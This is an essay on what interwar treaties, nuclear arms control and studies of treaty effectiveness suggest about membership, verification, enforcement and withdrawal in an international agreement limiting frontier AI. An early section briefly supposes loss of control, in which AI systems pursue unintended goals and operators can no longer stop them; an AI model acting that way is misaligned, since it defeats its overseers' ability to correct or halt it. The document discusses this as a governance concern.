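# What past international agreements teach about governing advanced AI: membership, verification, enforcement and national interest

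## Why states make agreements they may not keep, and what an AI agreement would ask of them

International agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be treaties, or looser arrangements between governments, that limit how states and companies build and use the most capable AI systems. Their proponents usually argue from earlier agreements. Over the past century, states have used treaties to try to restrain battleships, nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases. Some agreements largely failed, as the League of Nations did at keeping the peace after 1919. Others largely worked, including the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals. Whether that record applies to AI depends on what governments would be trying to restrain, which is harder to define than a battleship.

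### What there would be to restrain

Researchers use the term transformative AI for systems able to change economies, armies and science on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a definition of this kind in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared it with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous, since nobody had said what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Such definitions are too vague for a treaty. Negotiators need something an inspector could count in the advanced systems that lead towards transformative AI, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

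The AI dangers that worry governments extend beyond the developer's country. A group that uses a model to help engineer a pandemic could live outside the country where a company trained it, and the infection would spread regardless. Accidents could also affect many countries if their banks or power grids run on the same faulty system. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and their operators can no longer stop them. An arms race increases all of these risks, because a government that fears a rival's military AI has reason to deploy its own early and test it less. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, treats the gravest of these risks as a danger to all of humanity, including people in states that develop no AI (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). The likelihood of such outcomes is disputed. Finke's analysis assumes that signatories would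 rate the risk from AI about as highly as governments in the 1960s rated the risk of nuclear war. Governments that rated it lower would accept less inspection.

An AI agreement could restrict training, release or military use. A cap on training would forbid any run that uses more than a set amount of compute, the processing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Finke discusses a cap of this kind and points out that it would slow progress without stopping it, because better data and better algorithms get more out of the same compute. A rule on release would forbid companies to deploy a model before it has passed agreed tests. A military rule could, for example, keep AI out of particular weapons. These rules would affect different states, since only a few countries can house a frontier training run, whereas a rule on deployment matters wherever somebody can run a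 model.

### No authority above the parties

A state that halts a training run immediately loses income and perhaps military standing, while the added safety benefits everyone, including its rivals. Suppose ten governments would all prefer that all of them hold back rather than that none do. Each would still do best if the other nine held back while it carried on, and each knows that the others can work this out. So all ten may carry on, even though they would all be better off holding back. Political scientists call this a collective-action problem. Within a country, a government can solve it by taxing or fining those who do not contribute, but no body has that power over states.

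*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes collective-action problems from races, in which competitive pressure undermines safety directly. In a collective-action problem, the parties may agree that a safety measure would benefit all of them and still not adopt it, because each hopes to free-ride on the others' efforts or cannot make its own promise believable. Elections make promises even less believable, because cooperation on AI would have to last for years or decades, and a new leader may care more about competitiveness than the one who signed the agreement.

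Some agreements give states little reason to break them. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because a new technology required rules that worked across borders. A state that broke those rules would mostly have disrupted its own telegrams. A common format for reporting AI incidents might work similarly, but a cap on training would not, because a state would gain from breaking it.

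A government can free ride by staying outside an agreement and benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining itself. It can also join and cheat in secret, or comply until quickly acquiring the forbidden capability looks worthwhile and then leave, which arms-control specialists call breakout. Treaty law and treaty design offer some protection against each, though less than a newcomer to the subject might expect.

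A state can sign a treaty and still stay outside it. Many treaties bind a signatory only once it ratifies them, often through a vote in its legislature. Until then, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the world's nuclear inspections, a signature expresses only a willingness to continue the process, together with a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A president can therefore take credit for signing a treaty whose obligations the legislature never accepts.

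The parties guard against secret cheating through verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether everyone is keeping the agreement. Enforcement is what the others do to change the behaviour of a state that breaks the agreement or stays outside it. An inspector's discovery of an undeclared data centre is part of verification, and enforcement begins only when the others act against the state that built it.

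How the other parties can respond to a breach depends heavily on the subject of the treaty. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade, human rights and disarmament treaties. In trade, each party opens its market in exchange for access to the others' markets, so a state harmed by a breach has a motive to complain and a concession it can withdraw. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, and a government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing from the other parties. In disarmament, one state acting alone can endanger everybody, so treaties rely on independent inspection. A limit on advanced AI looks most like disarmament. The parties could not respond to a dangerous training run by withdrawing safety from the offender alone, and if they resumed their own training in response, they would bring back the danger the treaty was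 meant to remove.

A state can often leave a treaty lawfully. Finke sets out the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). A party may leave under the treaty's withdrawal clause, which sets the terms and notice period, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no such clause, a party has no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke finds it hard to predict what would meet that test for an AI agreement, but thinks it would likely be met if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

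Writers on AI disagree about how easy it should be to leave an agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and started to build, members would want to be free in time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against AI that far surpasses human abilities, requires twelve months' notice. During that time the departing state must give up its large chip clusters under supervision, and it may face "Protective Actions" if it later engages in dangerous AI work. The drafters fear that one departure would set off others, while Finke fears that a state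 which cannot leave legally will break the treaty.

This reflects different assumptions about power. The draft assumes a coalition strong enough to disarm a member as it withdraws, whereas Finke deliberately assumes that members cannot halt one another's development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. If Finke's assumption is right, the stricter clause would fail when the members needed it.

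Any treaty of restraint, whether on warships or chips, therefore raises the same three questions: who must join, how the parties check compliance, and what makes states comply when their interests pull the other way. For AI, Finke proposes that the members of NATO and China join, with pressure on all other states to follow. That is a small group for a modern treaty, but its two leading members are also the two main rivals. Finke uses an estimate that puts their models about seven months apart in capability.

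### What the record of treaties can show

Case studies examine these questions one treaty at a time, and someone who looks hard enough can find one to support almost any conclusion. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pools many studies instead. The team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combined them statistically and covered 53 treaties. The team converted the results to a common scale so that a change in child labour could be compared with a change in trade flows. In an earlier published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team had committed to comparing treaties by subject and by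 enforcement, which makes it less likely that they picked the main comparisons afterwards because the results looked striking.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and a few were associated with harm. For instance, the studies found more child labour after states joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for ignoring them. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaint, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, as Poirier and Hoffman report in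 *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums did better, which is mildly encouraging for AI because so few states matter at the frontier. The effects were largest when researchers measured from signing, much smaller when they measured from ratification, and absent when they measured from entry into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, in which Hoffman sums up the work. The team takes this as a sign that treaties work more through socialization, the pressure and persuasion that surround a negotiation, than through legal force. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already begun to change course.

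The study's title claims more than its evidence supports. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties outside trade either did not work or have not been rigorously studied, and a treaty that has not been rigorously studied may still have worked. The study covered only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that states have concluded. It also included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow, which writers on AI often cite.

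The finding on enforcement is a correlation, and states that accept penalties in advance may be the ones that already meant to comply. It also uses a narrow definition of enforcement. In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier describes enforcement as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority delivers, which would exclude a rival building more missiles in response to a breach. Poirier adds that trade and finance treaties worked with or without such a mechanism, as one would expect if the parties can retaliate themselves.

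Before this review, many scholars of international law were more optimistic, because states comply with most of their treaties most of the time and are seldom punished when they do not. A group that included the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that breaches come mainly from ambiguous wording, weak administrations and unforeseen change, and that consultation, technical help and openness can fix them. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is high and punishment rare, but rejects the group's conclusion.

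Downs and colleagues describe orchestras that switch to easier pieces after their rehearsal time is cut. A school board member counts their wrong notes, finds no more than in a district without cuts, and wrongly decides that rehearsals are useless. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating something they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaties required little. The depth of cooperation is what matters. Downs and colleagues measure it by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

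Treaties that require deeper concessions need stronger enforcement, as a simple model shows. Suppose two states each levy tariffs of 100 percent and consider a treaty to lower them. Deeper cuts make both better off, but the gain from cheating while the other side complies grows faster than the gain from complying. The only deterrent is the threat that the victim will suspend the treaty for some number of periods. If the states discount the future at about 5 percent a period, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Longer suspensions support deeper cuts, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Although these figures are specific to the hypothetical example, in general a punishment works when it costs the cheat at least as much as the cheat stood to gain, regardless of the harm to the victim.

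Downs and colleagues cite trade as evidence, because its rules and penalties became stricter together. Under the older trading system, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a state could veto a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once in its history. When members accepted more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, under which retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Some arms agreements at the end of the Cold War weaken the case, because they required deep cuts but had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have built otherwise. They also concede that they cannot directly observe how many treaties give states a real temptation to cheat.

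Even so, the argument changes what would count as success for an AI agreement. If governments set a compute cap above what their companies planned to use, compliance would be perfect and nothing would change. A cap low enough to constrain them would give the leading developer a reason to cheat from the first day. The argument also helps explain why the later review found no benefit from transparency. Downs and colleagues, borrowing from the strategist Fred Iklé, note that detection restrains a state through the reaction it provokes. Where no reaction follows, there is little reason to expect inspection to help.

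### Whether nuclear history is a fair comparison

Most writers who look to the past for guidance on AI rely on the history of one technology rather than on averages over 53 treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the IAEA prominent among their models.

Critics say that nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the comparison to hold. AI has uses across the whole economy, software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and nothing like Hiroshima has produced agreement that the danger is real. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, add that further nuclear weapons bring a state little once it can be sure of striking back after an attack. Nobody has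 identified a comparable level at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, and a government that sees no such level will find it harder to agree to stop.

Hatz answers that much of this criticism misunderstands the purpose of the comparison. Few of the 43 works propose copying a nuclear institution whole. Some use concepts such as deterrence to describe a rivalry, even where the details differ. Others look for warnings, such as a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software. Others note that statesmen seriously discussed international ownership of atomic energy after 1945, and argue that equally drastic ideas deserve consideration now.

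This defence of the reading is reasonable but limited. A precedent for discussing a bold plan is not evidence that the plan would work, especially when the original was never adopted. Warnings from history also depend on the cases being alike. If the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it would have locked in an American lead, that refusal is relevant to AI only if a rival would see a lead in AI the same way. Hatz also reports the objection that every such lesson comes from a single case, so we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

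Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks both sides of the dispute oversimplify the nuclear past. Critics often say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI has none. In Röhrlich's account, most proliferation crises were disagreements about where that line lay. States settled it through political, legal and technical bargaining, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were seldom the most reliable available. The shock of Hiroshima did not produce a quick consensus either. Several founders of the nuclear order doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading, and it took more than a decade to set up the first international authority.

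The absence of an obvious line in AI therefore does not prove that governments could not draw one, but they would have less to base it on than nuclear negotiators did. Every nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, so negotiators could argue over those materials. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, but a limit on compute could be set at any number. The economist Thomas Schelling held that the strongest limits in war are simple and mark a difference in kind, not degree. Enemies could settle on "no gas" without talking, but not on "some gas". A compute cap is like "some gas" because negotiators would have to choose a figure. They would also have to keep revising it, since better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of compute can do.

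## The League of Nations and the interwar arms treaties, 1919 to 1939

The victors of the First World War tried to create the authority above states that earlier treaties had lacked by founding the League of Nations, a permanent organisation with its seat in Geneva, which came into existence in January 1920. Its members promised to bring their disputes before it, to reduce their armaments and to act together against any member that went to war in breach of its promises. Over the next two decades governments also capped their battleships by treaty, disarmed Germany under foreign inspection and renounced war. All of these arrangements had broken down by 1939, but at very different speeds. The battleship limits restrained the world's strongest navies for more than a decade.

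### How the League's founders meant it to work

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the war with Germany. The US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* gives the text with notes on how states applied it. Under Article 10, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to protect both from outside attack. Every member had one vote in the Assembly. The smaller Council had permanent seats for the great powers and temporary ones for a few other states. Article 5 required both bodies to decide unanimously unless the Covenant provided otherwise.

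One exception to the League's unanimity rule covered reports on disputes under Article 15. The votes of the parties to the dispute did not count, so neither could veto a judgement on its own conduct. Even a unanimous report, however, committed members only to not making war on a party that followed its recommendations. If the Council could not agree, each member kept the right to do whatever it thought necessary. A state could therefore submit its dispute, wait three months after the report and then attack an opponent that had rejected the recommendations, all without breaking the Covenant.

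Under Article 16 of the League Covenant, a member that went to war in disregard of its promises was automatically deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others, who undertook to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The commitment to use armed force was weaker, since the Council could only recommend what each government should contribute.

The automatic trade ban lasted less than two years. On 4 October 1921 the Assembly adopted resolutions on how to apply Article 16, which are reprinted in Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*, a New Zealand newspaper page from December 1935. Each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, though the Council could give its opinion and recommend a date for sanctions to begin. Sanctions would start mildly and tighten if the war went on, and some members could postpone their part if that reduced their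 losses. The resolutions were provisional guidance until formal amendments took effect, but too few states ratified the amendments, so the guidance stayed in use.

The change was defensible, because no parliament was likely to let a meeting in Geneva decide when its country's trade with a neighbour would stop. But under Article 16 as written in 1919, an aggressor had faced a certain and total loss of trade. After 1921 it could expect a negotiation, and could try to persuade each government separately.

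Disarmament under Article 8 depended on the guarantees in Articles 10 and 16. Members accepted that peace required them to cut their arms to the lowest level consistent with national safety, and the Council was to draw up plans for governments to consider. To show that they were keeping to the plans, members promised to exchange "full and frank information" about their forces, but nobody gained a right to inspect them. A League-era text in Derechos' *Defining International Aggression* explains why the plans achieved so little. The guarantees were too indefinite, and the unanimity rule made them more uncertain, so states that felt threatened would not give up weapons in exchange for them. The general disarmament conference opened only in February 1932 and produced no treaty.

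A member could leave after two years' notice, provided that it had fulfilled all its international obligations by the time it left.

### Who belonged, and when

President Woodrow Wilson had pressed for the League harder than any other leader, but the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. *The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate* (Finch, 1920) records that the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles twice on 19 November 1919, by 39 to 55 with reservations attached and by 38 to 53 without them. On 19 March 1920, the Senate voted 49 to 35 for ratification with reservations, seven votes short of two-thirds.

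The reservations came from Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader, who objected above all to Article 10. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*, only about a dozen senators opposed the League on any terms. Britain and France indicated that they could accept Lodge's changes, but Wilson told loyal senators to vote against the amended treaty. It would probably have passed if he had compromised, but the United States would then have joined without Article 10, a major concession. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237* (1920) shows that the Senate voted 56 to 26 to refuse any obligation to defend another country's territory, with arms or resources, unless Congress ordered it in each case.

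The other great powers came and went, as the US State Department's membership list shows.

| State | Joined | Notice of withdrawal, or expulsion | Membership ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France | January 1920 | none before 1940 | |
| Japan | January 1920 | notice, March 1933 | March 1935 |
| Italy | January 1920 | notice, December 1937 | December 1939 |
| Germany | September 1926 | notice, October 1933 | October 1935 |
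| Soviet Union | September 1934 | expelled after attacking Finland | December 1939 |
| United States | never | | |

Germany and the Soviet Union were both formally members of the League for thirteen months, but Germany had stopped attending before the Soviet Union joined. Of the 63 states that ever joined, 18 had left by the time the League ended, including one that was expelled. Members were required to meet their obligations before leaving, but this condition had no effect. Japan's membership ended while its army occupied Manchuria, and Italy's ended while its army occupied Ethiopia.

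### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

On 18 September 1931 an explosion damaged a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in the Chinese region of Manchuria. The Japanese army, whose own officers may have planted the bomb, blamed Chinese nationalists and began to seize the region. China appealed to the League. On 30 September the League's Council adopted a resolution noting Japan's promise to withdraw its troops into the railway zone, where they had been stationed before. Japan accepted the resolution, but its army kept advancing.

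On 24 October the Council voted on a resolution calling on Japan to complete its withdrawal before the next meeting, on 16 November (League of Nations, 1931). Only Japan voted against it. Because China had appealed under Article 11, the general clause on threats to peace, the rule excluding the disputing parties' votes did not apply, and Japan's vote was enough to keep the resolution from becoming binding.

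Two days later the Irish delegate reported home in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)* (Lester, 1931). He described a heavy moral defeat for Japan and credited the League with preventing war and forcing a first-class power to answer before the Council. He added that the Council would have to go further if Japan had not withdrawn by the deadline. Japan ignored the deadline, and the Council did not go further. The letter shows that, at the time, an informed insider could still believe that embarrassment would work on a government whose army was winning.

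The United States sent a representative to sit with the Council for the first time that month, but it did not always push for action. A chronology on ibiblio records that on 23 September the Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, opposed sending a commission of inquiry, after Japan's ambassador had persuaded him that pressure would only weaken the civilians in the Japanese cabinet. The US State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine* notes that governments were also reluctant to impose sanctions in the middle of the Depression. Stimson settled for declaring that the United States would not recognise arrangements that violated its treaty rights.

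In December the Council appointed a commission under the British peer Lord Lytton. By the time it reached Manchuria in the spring of 1932, Japan had set up a puppet state there called Manchukuo. The commission reported in October 1932, more than a year after the explosion. It concluded that the Japanese operations could not count as self-defence, according to EBSCO's *Manchuria occupation*, and advised against recognising Manchukuo. It also criticised China and proposed a detailed settlement between the two countries.

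The Assembly took up the matter under Article 15, which gave Japan no veto. TIME's *World v. Japan* noted at the time that the Assembly's own report branded Japan an aggressor only by implication and recommended recognition of Japanese interests in Manchuria. The Assembly adopted the report on 24 February 1933 by 42 votes to 1. TIME's *Crushing Verdict* reported that Siam abstained and thirteen other members were absent or did not vote.

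No sanctions followed. Article 16 provided for them only against a member that had resorted to war, and the report did not state that Japan had. Neither side had declared war. The members resolved to avoid isolated action and to consult one another and interested non-member states, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 27 March. Japan kept Manchuria even though the League had checked the facts thoroughly and reached a nearly unanimous judgement.

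### Ethiopia, 1935 and 1936

Manchuria was far from Europe, and the facts were complicated enough for cautious governments to excuse inaction. They had much less excuse when Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, on 3 October 1935. Four days later the members of the Council found that Italy had violated the Covenant, and some fifty governments then agreed to apply sanctions, which began on 18 November.

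The sanctions were extensive, though much weaker than the complete break required by Article 16. Participating states banned arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped buying Italian goods, and stopped selling Italy a list of materials that included rubber, tin, aluminium and several metals used in making steel. Oil, coal and steel itself were not on the list. Its drafters had limited it to goods that League members largely controlled, arguing that an embargo on goods available elsewhere would only hand the market to non-members.

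The United States was the country outside the League that mattered most for an oil embargo. Its neutrality law allowed the president to embargo arms but not petroleum. He asked American companies to limit their sales, but their shipments to Italy rose. In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that an oil embargo by all members would take effect in about three to three and a half months if the Americans kept their sales to the earlier, lower level. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later told Hitler that oil sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He had reasons to exaggerate, and Italy had stockpiled fuel. But even by the experts' slower estimate, an embargo begun in November 1935 would have taken effect before the Ethiopian capital fell in May.

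Britain and France could have done Italy more damage even without American help. Italy's troops and supplies reached East Africa through the Suez Canal, which British forces in Egypt could have closed. An 1888 convention guaranteed free passage in war and peace, but League members had agreed in Article 20 of the Covenant that the Covenant overrode any inconsistent obligations among themselves. The main obstacle was the risk of war. Mussolini had signalled that he would treat an oil embargo as a hostile act, and closing the canal would have been more clearly hostile. The British navy expected to beat Italy's but feared losing ships that it would need against Japan.

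Britain and France avoided severe sanctions on Italy mainly because they wanted its support against Germany. Germany had announced in March 1935 that it was rearming, and in April Britain, France and Italy had met at Stresa to form a front against it. French generals were counting on a friendly Italy so that they could move troops from the Alps to the German border. Sanctions severe enough to save Ethiopia might have driven Italy towards Germany.

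Britain and France applied sanctions to Italy while looking for a bargain with it. In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, agreed on a plan under which Ethiopia would cede large territories to Italy and open much of its south to Italian settlement, in return for an outlet to the sea. The plan leaked to the French press within days. It caused uproar in Britain, where more than ten million people had supported economic sanctions in an unofficial ballot earlier that year. Hoare resigned and the plan was abandoned, but the proposal for an oil embargo, which governments had put off during the talks, had lost much of its momentum.

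In March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised, and France became even less willing to confront Italy. The Italians took Addis Ababa on 5 May, and the League lifted its sanctions on 15 July. In 1937 Italy joined a pact with Germany and Japan, then gave notice that it would leave the League. Britain and France had held back to keep Italy as an ally, but they lost it anyway and failed to protect Ethiopia.

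The sanctions sharply reduced Italian exports and drained the country's gold reserves, but they worked slowly and were expensive for some of the states that applied them. Yugoslavia, for example, gave up one of its main export markets. Under Article 16, members had promised to support one another to spread such losses, but they provided little support. The heaviest losses fell on Italy's neighbours and trading partners, whose cooperation mattered most, while distant members could take part at little cost.

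### The dispute the League did settle

In October 1925 Greek and Bulgarian soldiers exchanged fire on the border, and the Greek army advanced into Bulgaria. Bulgaria appealed to the League. The Council met in Paris within days and called on both sides to withdraw behind their frontiers within 60 hours, while British, French and Italian officers went to observe the withdrawal. The Greeks left in time. A commission of inquiry then found Greece responsible, and Greece paid compensation.

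Stimson had the Balkan dispute in mind when he resisted sending a military commission to Manchuria. Early in the Manchurian crisis, in a telegram titled *The Secretary of State to the Minister in China (Johnson)* in the US State Department's records, he argued that the Balkan dispute had concerned a line between two countries and that conditions in Manchuria were entirely different. He was right that a frontier makes facts easier to establish. Japanese troops were already stationed along the railway in Manchuria, so no border crossing marked the start of the invasion.

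Clear facts were not enough to stop Italy in Ethiopia. The violation was plain to everybody once the Italian army had crossed the frontier, and the Council identified Italy as the aggressor in four days. The case differed from the Greek invasion of Bulgaria in 1925 in the relation between the offender and the states that would have to act. Greece was a small country, exposed to the navies of the powers on the Council. Those powers agreed with one another and wanted nothing from Greece that was worth a Balkan war. Greece also had little to gain by holding a strip of Bulgarian territory.

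The Greeks could compare their treatment with the Corfu case of 1923, when Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island after the murder of an Italian general, and the great powers made Greece pay Italy. Little more than two years later, Greece had to pay again, this time as the occupier.

### Battleships by ratio

The most successful arms limit of the period came from outside the League. In November 1921 the United States invited the other naval powers to Washington, where Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened by proposing that Britain, Japan and the United States scrap 66 battleships, built or unfinished. Five states signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. It also limited aircraft carriers, capped the size of individual ships and, with some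 exceptions, stopped new battleship construction for ten years.

For the three largest navies, the agreed limits were close to what each could have hoped for without a treaty. Britain was deep in debt and could not outbuild the United States, where Congress did not want to pay for a race the country could have won. Japan was spending roughly a third of its state budget on the navy and still falling behind. It disliked the three-to-five ratio and accepted it only when the others agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. With no strong American base nearby, Japan could expect to dominate its own waters with a smaller fleet. American codebreakers also helped by reading the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates how far they could retreat.

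In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht uses this alignment of interests to argue that AI agreements will also have to wait for the right moment.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Its parties notified one another when they laid down a ship, gave its dimensions and followed agreed rules for scrapping. Otherwise they relied on naval attachés, budgets and newspapers. This was good enough for counting battleships, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that people could see, and a party could not have hidden an extra one for long. A ship's weight was easier to hide. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to enter dock at Gibraltar after an explosion on board, and the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit but did little about it.

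The treaty's larger weakness was that it limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies began to compete in building cruisers of the maximum size. In 1930 the three main powers closed that gap with another treaty, concluded in London. The new treaty also turned many Japanese officers against naval limits altogether, because they thought their government had accepted too few ships. Later that year a nationalist shot Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had defended the treaty.

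By then the 1922 treaty was losing its value for Japan. The Japanese army was about to conquer Manchuria, and naval planners increasingly expected to fight the United States. In 1934 Japan demanded naval equality. The other powers refused, and in December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. The Washington treaty is hard to grade by that test. The navies scrapped existing ships and cancelled others, but Congress might never have paid for the American fleet that the other powers feared. The treaty did add assurance, because each government could stop building without having to guess whether its rivals would stop too.

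### Inspected Germany, and a pact without inspectors

The Treaty of Versailles imposed the most intrusive inspection of the period on Germany, a defeated state. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. From 1920, an Allied commission with several hundred officers travelled the country to supervise the destruction of weapons. By the time it left in early 1927, it had disposed of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles. German officials hid stocks, delayed visits and warned factories in advance. The commission concluded in its final report that Germany had not disarmed in good faith.

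The German army also moved forbidden work out of the inspectors' reach. From the mid-1920s it trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and later tank crews at Kazan, where the Allied commission had no right to go. Inspection still achieved a good deal, and the Germany of 1927 could not have fought France. But inspection was effective only as long as the Allies were willing to act on it. Germany openly announced an air force and conscription in March 1935, so no inspector was needed to detect the breach. The League Council condemned it, but in June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy of 35 percent of British tonnage.

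The one-sided disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles weakened the system from the start. In 1919 the Allies told Germany that its disarmament would hasten a general reduction of armaments. That reduction never came, and when Hitler's government left the disarmament conference in October 1933, it blamed the heavily armed states for failing to disarm. No fair treaty would have satisfied Hitler, but the complaint was true enough to persuade many people in Britain that Versailles was not worth enforcing.

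In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact had no inspectors, sanctions or organisation. More than sixty states eventually joined, including Germany, Italy and Japan. The US Senate, which had twice refused the League, approved the pact by 85 votes to 1. Senators could support it readily because it did not oblige the United States to do anything about other countries' wars. Governments appealed to the pact over Manchuria without result. It had a longer effect on the law, since prosecutors after 1945 relied on it when they charged German and Japanese leaders with waging aggressive war.

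### Would American membership have saved the League?

The League's failure is often blamed on the absence of the United States, and there is some truth in this. An oil embargo on Italy looked futile because the United States could still sell it oil, and any naval blockade risked a clash with American merchant ships. Members had the American absence in mind when they softened Article 16 in 1921, and their resolutions included a clause on seeking the cooperation of non-members. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that the League worked less well without the Americans but may have been bound to fail anyway.

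It is harder to argue that membership would have changed the outcome, given the terms on which the Senate was prepared to join. If the United States had joined but disclaimed Article 10, it would have had a permanent seat on the Council, and so a veto over most decisions, with no duty to defend other members. Over Manchuria, American officials took part in the Council's discussions and had their own treaties with Japan to uphold, yet they declined to use sanctions. I see little reason why membership would have changed their minds during the Depression.

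Ethiopia better supports the popular account, which blames the League's failure on American absence, because oil was a gap in the sanctions that American law could have closed. But the Suez Canal was another gap, and Britain could have closed it. Britain and France had the means to stop Italy but chose to keep it as a possible ally. American membership might have made it easier for them to be firm, but France would still have faced the German army on its border.

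### What carries over to AI

An AI agreement would suffer more from the absence of the United States than the League did. Most of the states that might attack one another in 1920 were in the League or soon would be. Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies, many of them American, and a cap on training that did not cover them would mainly restrain the countries already behind, much like a Washington naval treaty that left out the largest navy. Supporters might therefore be tempted to accept almost any condition for American membership, particularly since the United States is now reluctant to accept binding limits. Lodge's reservations show what such conditions could look like. If the United States joined on the condition that it would decide case by case whether to admit inspectors, the agreement could not guarantee inspections of its most important member, which are the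 main reason to want that member in it.

Sanctions over AI would also hurt the states that imposed them. If a government stopped selling chips to an offender, its own companies would lose a market, and if it refused the offender's models, its businesses might lose access to the best tools available. Oil came from many countries in 1935, whereas the most advanced chips depend on a short chain of suppliers, so a chip embargo that included those suppliers would be harder to evade than an oil embargo would have been. This helps only against a state that needs to buy from those suppliers. If the offender were the United States, the others would be trying to punish the country that designs most of the chips and guarantees the defence of many of them. Britain and France avoided stronger sanctions in 1935 partly to keep Italy as an ally, and the United States is a much more valuable ally than Italy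 was.

The naval treaty is the most encouraging precedent, but it also depended the most on circumstances. It held while each of the main parties preferred the limit to a race, and they could count one another's battleships from a distance. Training runs are less visible, and the parties' interest in limiting compute could shift within months, for example if one company found a way to get far more out of the permitted amount. Companies would also have a strong incentive to put their effort into whatever the agreement left uncapped, as the navies did with cruisers. Inspectors confined to members' territory could miss a training run in a data centre abroad, just as the Allied officers in Germany could not visit Lipetsk.

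The interwar record also bears on how much notice a member should have to give before leaving a treaty. Japan's two years' notice under the naval treaty helped its rivals because a battleship took longer than that to build, so they could order new ships before any new Japanese battleship was ready. The League's notice period was just as long but did almost nothing for the other members, because Germany stopped taking part the day it gave notice and went on rearming. Finke's four-month notice period for an AI agreement is also based on building time. Germany's behaviour after October 1933 suggests that if the draft treaty against superintelligence required a powerful state to surrender its chips before leaving, the state would refuse unless the remaining members were ready to compel it.

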